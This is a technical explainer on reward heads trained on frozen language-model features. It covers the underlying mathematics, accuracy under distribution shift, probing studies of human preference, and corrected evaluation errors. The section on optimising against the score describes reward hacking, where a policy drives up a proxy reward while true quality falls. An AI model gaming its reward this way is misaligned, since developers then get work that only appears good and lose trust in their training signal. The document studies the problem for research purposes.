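# What reward heads on frozen representations can and cannot learn about human preferences

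## Reward heads and frozen representations

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, ideally a higher one for responses people prefer. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to choose among candidate answers. A typical reward model has two parts. A language model, the backbone, turns the text into a list of numbers, and a small function on top, the reward head, turns that list into a score. Developers usually train both parts on human preferences, but they can also leave the backbone unchanged, or "frozen", and train only the head. The head can then use only the information that the backbone already represents.

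### From text to a score

Given the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" and the response "Blot it, then soak it in cold water," the backbone splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Each layer in a stack then computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's output. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. In the models behind most chatbots, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole exchange.

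When a language model writes, a large matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for every token that could come next. A reward model needs a single score for the whole response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define the standard kind as a linear head over the same hidden state: one weight vector w, as long as the hidden state h, with the score

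r = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_D h_D.

Each weight sets how much one coordinate of the hidden state counts for or against a response.

A response has many tokens, each with its own hidden state, but the head takes one vector, so the designer has to pool the hidden states. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the default, which is to keep only the hidden state of the last real token. The common alternative is to average over all the response's tokens. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) do both at six layers and concatenate the results, which gives 30,720 numbers per response for a model with four billion parameters.

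### Learning the weights from comparisons

People find it hard to grade text on an absolute scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, saw this in early experiments and asked their labellers to pick the best of four responses instead. Most later work uses pairs, with a loss derived from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score and sets the probability that A beats B to

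P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the pooled hidden states have only two coordinates, h_A = (2, 1) and h_B = (1, 3), and the head's weights are w = (1, −0.5). Response A scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and response B scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The difference is 2, so the model gives A a probability of σ(2), or about 0.88, of being preferred. The loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13, if the labeller chose A, and about 2.13 if the labeller chose B. In the second case, training pushes the weights strongly towards raising B's score relative to A's. A head that scores both responses equally has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

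The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. For a linear head the difference is w·(h_A − h_B), so if the backbone gives two responses the same pooled vector, no choice of w can rank one above the other. Training the backbone can make the two vectors different, but freezing it rules this out.

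### Which weights training changes

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI built the design that most reward models still follow. They added a randomly initialized linear head to the final embedding of GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and trained the head and the model together. They started from the original language model rather than from the policy, the model whose responses are scored by the reward model and improved by training. In the November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert still gives a small linear head on a language model as the default architecture.

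Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to change the backbone. For a weight matrix W it learns two thin matrices B and A and uses W + BA in place of W, as the reward model in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) does. At rank 8, a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 gains 32,768 trainable weights beside its 4.2 million fixed ones. The designs differ enormously in size. These are rough counts for a backbone of two billion parameters whose hidden states have 2,048 coordinates:

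| Design | What training changes | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | One weight vector | About 2,000 |
| Small network as head | The network's two or three layers | About 0.5 to 1 million |
| LoRA plus head | Thin added matrices and the head | About 33,000 per adapted matrix at rank 8 |
| Full fine-tuning | Backbone and head | About 2 billion |

The plainest reason to freeze a representation is to save computation. In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) timed training on 10,000 samples. A three-layer network on stored hidden states took 28 seconds on a CPU, while LoRA training of Gemma-2B took 4,755 seconds on a GPU. The stored states can also be reused. A test that picks the best of 500 responses, across three language models and two datasets, needs six million passes through a conventional reward model, which can take over 100 hours of GPU time. With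 the hidden states on disk, a new head scores a million responses in about a minute. Sun and colleagues also found that results varied less from run to run. The paper argues for the method, and its preference labels came from other reward models rather than people, so its timings are more likely to hold for human data than its accuracy comparisons.

There is also a statistical argument for freezing the representation. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, point out that a very flexible reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail on new text, whereas a small probe on existing features has fewer ways to go wrong. Fine-tuning can also damage general-purpose features while it fits a new, randomly initialized head, a problem called feature distortion. The drawback of freezing is that the head cannot add what is missing if the features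 do not separate good responses from bad ones.

### Three meanings of "frozen"

Researchers use the word "frozen" for three different arrangements, and a result about one of them may not hold for another.

In the simplest setup, the backbone is a language model that has not been trained to score responses. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, fitted a linear probe (a linear classifier on fixed hidden states) to Ouro, a 2.6-billion-parameter model, using human comparisons released by Anthropic. The probe picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The head can also be nonlinear, as in *OR Else* (2026), which uses a network of about a million parameters on a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model.

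Some developers fine-tune a language model on preference pairs before freezing it and fitting new heads to its features. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, took the backbone of an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and fitted a linear layer to ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness and verbosity, using ordinary regression on a CPU. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* similarly trains a model with LoRA on 95,017 preference pairs, freezes it, and fits five linear probes on 9,400 pairs. These heads are as small as any others, but much of the learning about preference happened before the freeze, so their high accuracy is weak evidence about what an ordinary language model represents.

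The distinction between these two arrangements is blurred. Lambert notes that the "instruct" models companies release have already gone through a good deal of RLHF. A probe on one of them therefore uses features that human preferences have already influenced, even if nobody trained that model as a scorer.

"Frozen" can also mean that the scorer stays fixed during reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims, using rewards from probes on the activations of a fixed copy of the original model. The model being trained could raise its reward only by writing different text, because changes to its own hidden states did not affect the scorer. The probes use attention rather than a single weight vector and learned from another AI model's labels, so the study tells us more about frozen features than about human preference. *Real-Time Aligned Reward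 Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead uses the hidden states of the policy being trained. A fixed scorer can be an ordinary language model, a preference-trained backbone with a new head, or a reward model that developers fine-tuned in full and then stopped updating.

### Accuracy and distribution shift

The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the response people preferred gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues give half credit for a tie, so a head that gives every response the same score gets 50%. The measure ignores margins, so a pair with scores of 1.5 and −0.5 counts the same as one with 0.01 and 0.

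The realistic ceiling on a reward head's accuracy is below 100%, because people disagree. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (OpenAI, 2019) reports that its researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time when they labelled the same four-way comparisons for sentiment and summarisation, against 25% for guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers less often. An accuracy between 60% and 70% may therefore reflect a weak head, noisy labels or both.

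Accuracy also depends on how much the test text differs from the training text, which is called distribution shift. In a token-level shift, the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. Razin and colleagues create one by paraphrasing the responses in a chat dataset or translating them into another language. In a domain shift, the subject and task change, as when a reward model trained on chat has to rank answers to mathematics or programming problems. A head on frozen representations might handle token-level shifts well and domain shifts badly. Paraphrases may have similar hidden states, which would give them similar scores, but the coordinates that distinguish helpful chat replies may not distinguish correct proofs.

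### Optimising against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which means sampling n responses, scoring them all and keeping the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes this as a mildly optimised policy that needs no training.

Researchers measure how far such selection moves a model from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over responses from the new policy. For best-of-n the standard formula is

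KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

That gives 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so each further increase in divergence takes many more samples. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, for which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The formula is close when every full response is so improbable that samples rarely repeat, which is usually true of long answers but often not of one-word answers.

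Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Left alone, it can drift into incoherent text, so most implementations subtract a KL penalty. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues used, the policy maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, ρ the original model and β the strength of the penalty. Beirami and colleagues restate the known solution: the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. In the worked example above, with β = 1, the odds of producing A rather than B rise by a factor of e², about 7. Halving β raises the factor to about 55. A small error in the score can therefore become a large error in behaviour when the penalty is weak.

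The penalty also has to keep the policy near text on which the score is valid. The reward model learned from the original model's responses, but optimisation gradually moves the policy away from producing responses like those. This distribution shift is towards high-scoring responses, where mistaken high scores do the most damage.

To study that damage, researchers distinguish the proxy reward, which is the learned score being optimised, from the gold reward, a more trusted score used only to check the result. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a six-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label comparisons, then trained smaller proxies on those labels. Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls, and they observed it under both best-of-n and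 reinforcement learning. Unlike an overfitted model, which does badly on new examples of the task it trained on, an over-optimised policy gets better at earning its reward, but the reward is wrong. A gold reward that is itself a model can also be wrong, so agreement with it helps check the proxy but doesn't prove that people would be pleased.

### What the evidence has to settle

It is unclear how much of human preference a linear head can recover from an ordinary language model, and how much of the reported success comes from backbones that already had preference training. Kirin's 61.5% suggests that at least one small model contains a faint preference signal, but a larger model, another layer or cleaner labels might change the figure considerably. It is also unclear when having few trainable weights helps a head on a frozen backbone handle unfamiliar text and when it only keeps the head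 from adapting.

Accurately predicting preferences does not guarantee that a reward head will be useful in practice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which puts a linear head on frozen features from an image-and-text model, reports that higher preference accuracy does not always improve best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because the policy can keep moving towards whatever the fixed features fail to distinguish.

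## What mathematics says about a linear head on fixed features

Training a linear reward head on a frozen backbone is a standard problem in statistics. For each comparison, take the difference between the two pooled hidden states, v = h_chosen − h_rejected. The Bradley–Terry loss over n comparisons becomes

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−w·vᵢ)).

This is logistic regression, the usual method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a list of numbers. The inputs are the difference vectors, and every label is "yes". Because the features are fixed, the same mathematics applies whether the backbone is an ordinary language model or one that developers trained on preferences before freezing it.

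### Convexity

The gradient of the loss is −(1/n) Σᵢ σ(−w·vᵢ) vᵢ, so each comparison pulls the weights towards its difference vector. The strength of the pull, σ(−w·vᵢ), is close to 0 when the head ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, 0.5 when it scores the two equally, and close to 1 when it ranks them the wrong way by a wide margin. If the head is otherwise good, the mislabelled pairs therefore pull hardest on its weights.

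Along any direction u, the second derivative of the loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ σ(w·vᵢ) σ(−w·vᵢ) (u·vᵢ)².

Every term is zero or positive, so the loss is convex and training cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one. This guarantee does not hold for fine-tuning the backbone.

Different heads can reach the same training loss, even though the loss is convex. If u·vᵢ = 0 for every training pair, adding u to the weights leaves the training loss unchanged but can change how the head ranks new pairs. With 2,048 coordinates and 1,000 comparisons, at least 1,048 independent directions have this property. When there are fewer comparisons than coordinates and the difference vectors are linearly independent, a linear head can also rank every training pair correctly, even if the labels are random. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* has 30,720 features per response and only 9,400 pairs, so only its accuracy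 on held-out pairs is informative. When a head can rank every training pair correctly, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling towards zero as that head's weights are scaled up. Adding a penalty on the squared length of w gives the loss exactly one minimum.

### What a score means

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that comparisons determine only the differences between rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical result that, for a fixed list of items, comparisons determine the scores up to one constant if a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. In preference data for chatbots, labellers normally compare answers to the same prompt, so no chain connects an answer about wine stains to an answer about tax, and each prompt x has its own free constant c(x).

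A linear head trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt might score answers to two different prompts 1.5 and 0.3, but training never tests whether the first answer is better than the second. The comparisons leave undetermined a constant added to every score for a given prompt. This constant doesn't affect best-of-n, which compares answers to one prompt, or the ideal policy under a KL penalty, where it cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled. But it does change which answers a developer keeps when filtering a dataset by a fixed score.

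Differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt are meaningful. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, minimising the loss recovers the true parameters as data accumulate. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) summarises the long literature on this result.

### Distinctions that the features lack

A reward head gives two responses the same score if their pooled vectors are identical. If this is true of a fifth of the test pairs and ties get half credit, the head's accuracy is at most 90%. More labels or a larger or nonlinear head would not raise this limit, because the input would still be the same for both responses.

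A distinction can also be present but faint. Suppose that changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg moves the hidden state by only 0.01 along one direction. To prefer the safe dose with 88% probability, the head needs a reward gap of 2, and therefore a weight of 200 on that direction. A penalty on the length of w discourages such large weights, and the head also multiplies any noise along that direction by 200.

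### Prompts that change what people want

A linear head can fail even when the features contain all the relevant information. Suppose half of all prompts ask for a long answer (q = +1) and half for a short one (q = −1). Each answer is long (ℓ = +1) or short (ℓ = −1), and people always prefer the requested length, so the preference is the product qℓ. The table shows the hidden states if the backbone represents q and ℓ as separate coordinates, and the difference vectors with and without a third coordinate for qℓ.

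| Prompt asks for | Chosen (q, ℓ) | Rejected (q, ℓ) | Difference in (q, ℓ) | Difference in (q, ℓ, qℓ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long answer | (+1, +1) | (+1, −1) | (0, +2) | (0, +2, +2) |
| A short answer | (−1, −1) | (−1, +1) | (0, −2) | (0, −2, +2) |

Both answers share the prompt, so the q coordinate cancels and the head can use only length. A positive weight on length ranks every pair correctly when the prompt asks for a long answer and wrongly when it asks for a short one, and a negative weight does the reverse. A zero weight produces ties. Accuracy is 50% in all three cases, and the loss is lowest at zero weight. If the backbone also supplies the product qℓ, the weights (0, 0, 1) rank every pair correctly.

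An uneven mix of prompts can produce a length bias. If 70% of prompts ask for long answers, the best linear head on (q, ℓ) gives length a weight of about 0.42 and reaches 70% accuracy. This head rewards length on every prompt, although nobody in the example prefers longer answers regardless of the prompt.

A small nonlinear head solves the problem without changing the backbone, since qℓ = |q + ℓ| − 1 and a network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value, but the loss is then no longer convex in the head's weights. A linear head has to rely on the backbone to combine the prompt with the response. The last token's hidden state can reflect both, so a language model may well provide such combinations, but only experiments can show which ones. Formality, level of detail and choice of language raise the same issue as length, because what counts as good depends on the request.

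### Preferences that form a cycle

If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a reward model would need r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A to match them, which is impossible. Fine-tuning the whole model doesn't help, because it still gives each response a single score.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, replace the score with a short vector for each response. In two dimensions, with vectors a and b, their model sets the log-odds that A beats B to

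s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the log-odds. Three responses whose vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart form a cycle, in which each response beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 0.70. Setting a = (r_A, 1) and b = (r_B, 1) gives r_A − r_B, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case. Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough dimensions the construction can reproduce any pattern of pairwise log-odds. The construction needs one pass through the language model per response, whereas a model that takes both responses as input together needs one per pair.

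They tested it on four datasets built from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses. In one, honest responses beat truthful ones, truthful ones beat helpful ones and helpful ones beat honest ones. Their model, built on Gemma-2B, reached 100% accuracy on all four datasets, while Bradley–Terry reward models scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. Only the 50.0% result matches random guessing, although the paper's abstract likens the Bradley–Terry models' performance to it. The other three are close to two-thirds, the highest accuracy possible for a model that gives each response a single score when the test contains all three comparisons of each cycle equally often.

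Zhang and colleagues constructed these cycles themselves, so the experiment shows that their model can represent cycles but not how often human preferences contain them. Their model also beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, by 7.4 points with Gemma-2B and 1.3 points with an eight-billion-parameter Llama. The model's extra capacity could explain those gains even if the preference data contained no cycles.

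Such a model could also use frozen features. If its vectors are linear functions of the hidden states h_A and h_B, the log-odds that response A is preferred to response B are h_Aᵀ M h_B for some matrix M with Mᵀ = −M, and the loss is convex in M. However, a response no longer has a score of its own, so Zhang and colleagues have to average its log-odds against a set of other responses before they can train a policy.

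### How error shrinks with more comparisons

Suppose now that a linear head on the given features really can express what people want. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out how fast training finds it. They assume that the true reward is w*·h for known, fixed features h, and that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The features have length at most L and the weights have length at most B. They also require the weights to sum to zero, which removes the free constant when each feature simply marks one response. For D features and n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

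√[(ŵ − w*)ᵀ (S + λI) (ŵ − w*)] ≤ C √[(D + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB²],

where S = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ summarises the directions in which the training pairs differ, λ is any positive number, I is the identity matrix and C is a fixed constant.

When λ is very small, the square of the left side is approximately the average of ((ŵ − w*)·vᵢ)² over the training pairs, so the bound limits the typical error in the score gap on pairs like those in the data. The bound scales as √(D/n). Four times as many comparisons halve it, and a head with 30,720 inputs needs 15 times as many comparisons as one with 2,048 to get the same guarantee. Concatenating layers therefore requires more comparisons for the same guarantee, although the extra layers may supply distinctions that a single layer lacks.

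The factor γ makes the bound too loose to give useful numbers. It measures how much a label reveals about the size of the score gap when the gap is as large as it can be, which is little because people then almost always agree. The proof gives γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). If the largest possible gap, 2LB, is 4, the bound grows by a factor of about 57. The lemma has LB in the exponents instead of 2LB, but the proof's version is correct because two scores between −LB and LB can differ by 2LB.

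Labellers often rank several responses at once, and developers commonly split each ranking into pairs and treat the pairs as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that the estimates from this method also converge to the true weights. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives more precise estimates when the sample is large.

All of this assumes that the true reward is linear in the features. In the length example with only q and ℓ, more data would bring the head ever closer to the best linear weights, but those weights still rank half the pairs wrongly.

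### A well-fitted head can still mislead a policy

The bound limits errors only in directions that the training pairs cover. Suppose there are two features whose differences within pairs are uncorrelated, with a mean square of 1 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. A typical gap error of 0.1 could then come from an error of 0.1 in the first weight or 10 in the second. Test pairs from the same source would hardly reveal the second error, but the head's scores would be far off if a policy learned to write responses with a large second feature.

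Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with four possible responses and three features. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between a₁ and a₂, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining one, between a₂ and a₃, provides the only evidence about the first weight. The worse response, a₂, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When it does, the fitted first weight is positive (given enough comparisons of a₁ and a₂), and a policy that picks the highest score chooses a₁ or a₂. Both have a true reward at least 1 unit lower than a₄'s. More comparisons of a₁ and a₂ do not help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. The average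 error on the training pairs still shrinks towards zero, because the badly estimated direction appears in only one of them.

Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers the score of responses in poorly covered directions. They also argue that their analysis gives a reason for penalties that keep a policy close to the original model, where the data provide coverage. Labellers could also compare pairs whose differences point in directions that earlier comparisons missed.

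### How one comparison changes other scores

The bound describes where training ends up. Razin and colleagues instead follow a single step of gradient descent and ask what it does to a response outside the training set. With a fixed backbone, one training pair changes the score of a new response with hidden state h by exactly

Δr = η · σ(r_rejected − r_chosen) · h·(h_chosen − h_rejected),

where η is the learning rate. The score rises if h aligns better with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected one's.

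In the earlier example, h_A = (2, 1) and h_B = (1, 3), the scores were 1.5 and −0.5, and the labeller chose B. The difference vector is (−1, 2) and the middle factor is σ(2), or 0.88. With η = 0.1, the score of a new response with hidden state (1, 2) rises by 0.088 × 3, or about 0.26, while the score of one at (3, 1) falls by about 0.09. The wording of a new response affects these changes only through its hidden state. If the backbone gives paraphrases similar vectors, an update from one phrasing changes the scores of the others by similar amounts.

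Razin and colleagues contrast this with a reward based on the probabilities that the language model assigns to text:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is its starting point and β is a fixed scale. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, uses this reward implicitly. Here the effect of a training pair depends on which tokens the responses share. When a token in the new response differs from one in the chosen response, and each would have been likely in the other's place, raising the reward of the chosen response can lower the reward of the new one. Suppose that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "no" 0.1 in both contexts. By Razin and colleagues' formula, the coefficient that links a chosen "yes" to another "yes" is 0.42, but the coefficient that links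 it to "sure" is −0.48. With similar hidden states, training on "yes" therefore pushes "sure" down.

### Convergence and the theorem on unseen tokens

If some linear head can rank every training pair correctly, gradient descent on the loss converges to the direction of the max-margin separator, the shortest vector u with u·vᵢ ≥ 1 for every training pair. Razin and colleagues take this from a 2018 result by Soudry and co-workers on logistic regression. The separator can give small differences large weights. If one training pair differs by (2, 0) and another by (0, 1), the solution is (0.5, 1), because both pairs have to reach the same margin. The separator also has to rank mislabelled pairs as labelled, which matters when there are more features than comparisons, because a perfect fit is then always available. Stopping early or penalising large weights leads to a different head.

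The theorem comparing the two rewards assumes that the hidden states are fixed, that every training response is one token long, and that both models can fit the training set perfectly. With a small enough learning rate, both then reach 100% accuracy on the training pairs. On pairs made of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the log-probability reward has an accuracy of exactly 50%. Each token has its own row in the matrix that produces next-token scores, and training never changes the rows of unseen tokens. The two responses in such a pair therefore keep equal rewards, and a tie counts as half correct. After enough training, the linear head correctly ranks at least every pair that the max-margin separator ranks correctly.

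This guarantee holds only if the separator learned from the training pairs also points the right way on new text. The one-token assumption also makes the contrast sharper than it would be for real answers, which share most of their vocabulary with the training data.

### Experiments that trained the whole model

Razin and colleagues' theorem assumes a frozen backbone, but in their experiments they trained every parameter. The results therefore test whether the predicted contrast holds without the theorem's main assumption, and they do not compare frozen heads with fine-tuned reward models. Razin and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that a reward model with a fixed backbone, built by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, had performed competitively. That model's backbone had already been trained on preferences.

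The first experiment used 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts about whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones disagreement, as in "My judgement: never". Razin and colleagues then tested paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". Across four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, both rewards had an average accuracy of 1 on the original responses. On the paraphrases, the linear head's average stayed at 1 and the log-probability reward's fell to about 0.02. This is far below chance, so training had reversed the ranking of the paraphrases, as expected from the negative coefficients.

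The paper's only measurement on features from before this training is in a footnote. The max-margin separator computed from the original models' hidden states correctly ranked all the paraphrased pairs for instruction-tuned models and roughly 97% of them for base models. A frozen head would probably have passed this test too, but agreement and disagreement are much easier to tell apart than a good answer and a slightly better one.

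The larger comparison used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, whose labels come from an AI model, or on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. These are the average accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Linear head | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
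| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The linear head did better under token-level shifts, but paraphrasing alone still cut its accuracy on chat from 75.2% to 68.7%. Counting the RewardBench mathematics pairs as a token-level shift is questionable, since they come from a different dataset and probably differ in more than wording.

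Razin and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the gap. Averaging the hidden states over the whole response, or dropping π_ref from the log-probability reward, left the pattern unchanged on an eight-billion-parameter Llama. They also tested whether log-probability rewards do worse because the model must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. On a task about routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, the log-probability reward judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the linear head, although its language model never produced a valid route. A third kind of reward, the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a response is correct, behaved much like the linear head.

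Under domain shift, the linear head lost its advantage. After training on chat, it scored 51.3% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, barely above chance, while the log-probability reward scored 73.7%. On code, the linear head scored 75.4% and the log-probability reward 83.0%, and on RewardMATH both scored about 59%. The same linear-head design scored 98.8% on the RewardBench mathematics pairs after training on mathematics. A linear head can therefore learn a direction that separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it did not learn one from chat preferences. Training changed the backbone in both cases, so these figures do not show whether the original features already contained such a direction. Razin and colleagues leave open why the log-probability reward sometimes does better on a new subject.

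## Probing studies: how much human preference can be read from hidden states

In probing studies, researchers fit a small classifier to a model's hidden states without changing the model, which can show whether its original features separate good replies from bad ones. When the labels are human choices between two replies, a linear probe is a linear reward head on a frozen backbone.

### A worked case: Ouro and HH-RLHF

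Kirin probed Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. Each pass is called a loop. The data came from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose between two assistant replies at the end of a conversation. The two conversations in a pair are identical except for that last reply.

Kirin took the hidden states after the last loop and averaged them over the final 384 tokens, which gave 2,048 numbers for each reply in its context. The main probe was a logistic regression on the difference between the two vectors. It learned from 32,000 pairs, and Kirin tested it on 8,000 others:

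| Method | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer reply | 51.8% | 50.8 to 53.0 |
| Pick the reply whose vector has the larger norm (length) | 52.9% | 51.8 to 54.0 |
| Logistic regression on text length and norms | 52.9% | 51.8 to 54.0 |
| Linear probe trained on single replies | 60.8% | 59.7 to 61.9 |
| Linear probe trained on differences | 61.5% | 60.5 to 62.6 |
| Small network that scores each reply alone | 64.9% | 63.8 to 65.9 |
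| Small network that reads both replies together | 65.6% | 64.5 to 66.6 |

The main probe beats the regression on length and norms by 8.6 points, so it uses more than word count. It could still rely on length in subtler ways, which Kirin did not test. Adding the hidden states from the other three loops did not improve the probe.

### Why a linear probe cannot show how preference is stored

In the first version of the paper, Kirin argued that the model stores preference as a comparison between two replies rather than as a property of each. A linear probe cannot test this idea because, like any linear head, it scores each reply separately and subtracts, even when trained on differences. The two linear probes in the table differ only in how Kirin trained them, and the 0.7-point gap between them is small enough to be chance.

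A fairer test needs a network whose output can depend on how the two replies relate. Kirin's pair network received both replies' vectors, their difference and their elementwise product. It outperformed the network that scores each reply separately by 0.7 points (interval 0.0 to 1.4), which counts as unresolved under a rule Kirin set before fitting either network. The advantage disappeared when both networks used all four loops, and also on another version of Ouro. Scoring each reply separately therefore seems to lose little here, although Kirin tried only one family of small networks.

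### Why the first version reported 95%

The first version reported 95.2% for a 4.7-million-parameter network, which Kirin called the evaluator, and 84.5% for a linear probe, but both figures came from faulty tests.

The evaluator takes two replies in order, and a positive score means the first one wins. Kirin trained it with the order randomised but tested it with the preferred reply always first. Rerunning that test gave 94.9% accuracy, but putting the preferred reply second gave 19.2%. In 75.8% of pairs, the evaluator chose the first reply in both orders.

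The score s(A, B) is the sum of a content part, ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)], which changes sign when the replies swap places, and an order part, ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)], which does not. The order part averaged +1.26. If the preferred reply comes first and the content part is −0.5, the evaluator favours the wrong reply, but the total is +0.76 and the faulty test marks it correct. Using only the content part gives 64.7% accuracy on HH-RLHF's test split. The first version included a check, which found that scores moved in opposite directions when the replies swapped places (a correlation of −0.94). Adding a constant to every score does not change a correlation, so the check could not detect the problem. A linear head that scores replies one at a time cannot have this order bias.

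The linear probe's data contained every pair twice, once as the difference vector v and once as −v with the opposite label. Kirin had split these rows at random, so the test set contained negated copies of training rows, and a probe without an intercept that classifies v correctly must also classify −v correctly. The same mistake lowered the single-reply probe's accuracy to 21.75%, far below chance. For 74% of its test replies, the training set contained the other reply from the same conversation, with the opposite label, and the probe tended to repeat that label. This low score was the first version's main evidence that preference is a comparison. When both replies in each pair are kept on the same side of the split, the single-reply probe's accuracy is 54.9%.

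**Keeping the end of the text.** The second version fixed those two errors but cut long conversations after the first 384 tokens. The replies come last, so in 615 of the 8,000 test pairs the cut removed the only text that differed. Another 34 pairs were identical even before the cut. All 649 pairs had a score of exactly zero, which the code counted as an error. The probe, which read all four loops, was right on 61.5% of the other 7,351 pairs, but counting the ties as errors lowered the reported accuracy to 56.5%. Giving the ties half credit raises it to 60.6%.

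### Other models, layers and sizes

Ouro is an unusual model, but ordinary transformers give similar results. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained linear probes on only 500 labelled pairs. They compared each pretrained model with a version that had been through preference training:

| Model | HH-RLHF, pretrained | HH-RLHF, preference-trained | Nectar, pretrained | Nectar, preference-trained |
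|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% | 59.4% | 75.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 61.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 57.7% | 77.7% | 79.4% |

Nectar's labels come from GPT-4, so its higher figures do not measure human preference. On oasst2, a multilingual collection of conversations that volunteers ranked, the probes reached 65% to 69%. The table's margins of error, 1.5 to 4 points, are larger than most of the differences between pretrained and preference-trained models. On these datasets, linear probes therefore perform about as well on a pretrained model's features as on a preference-trained model's.

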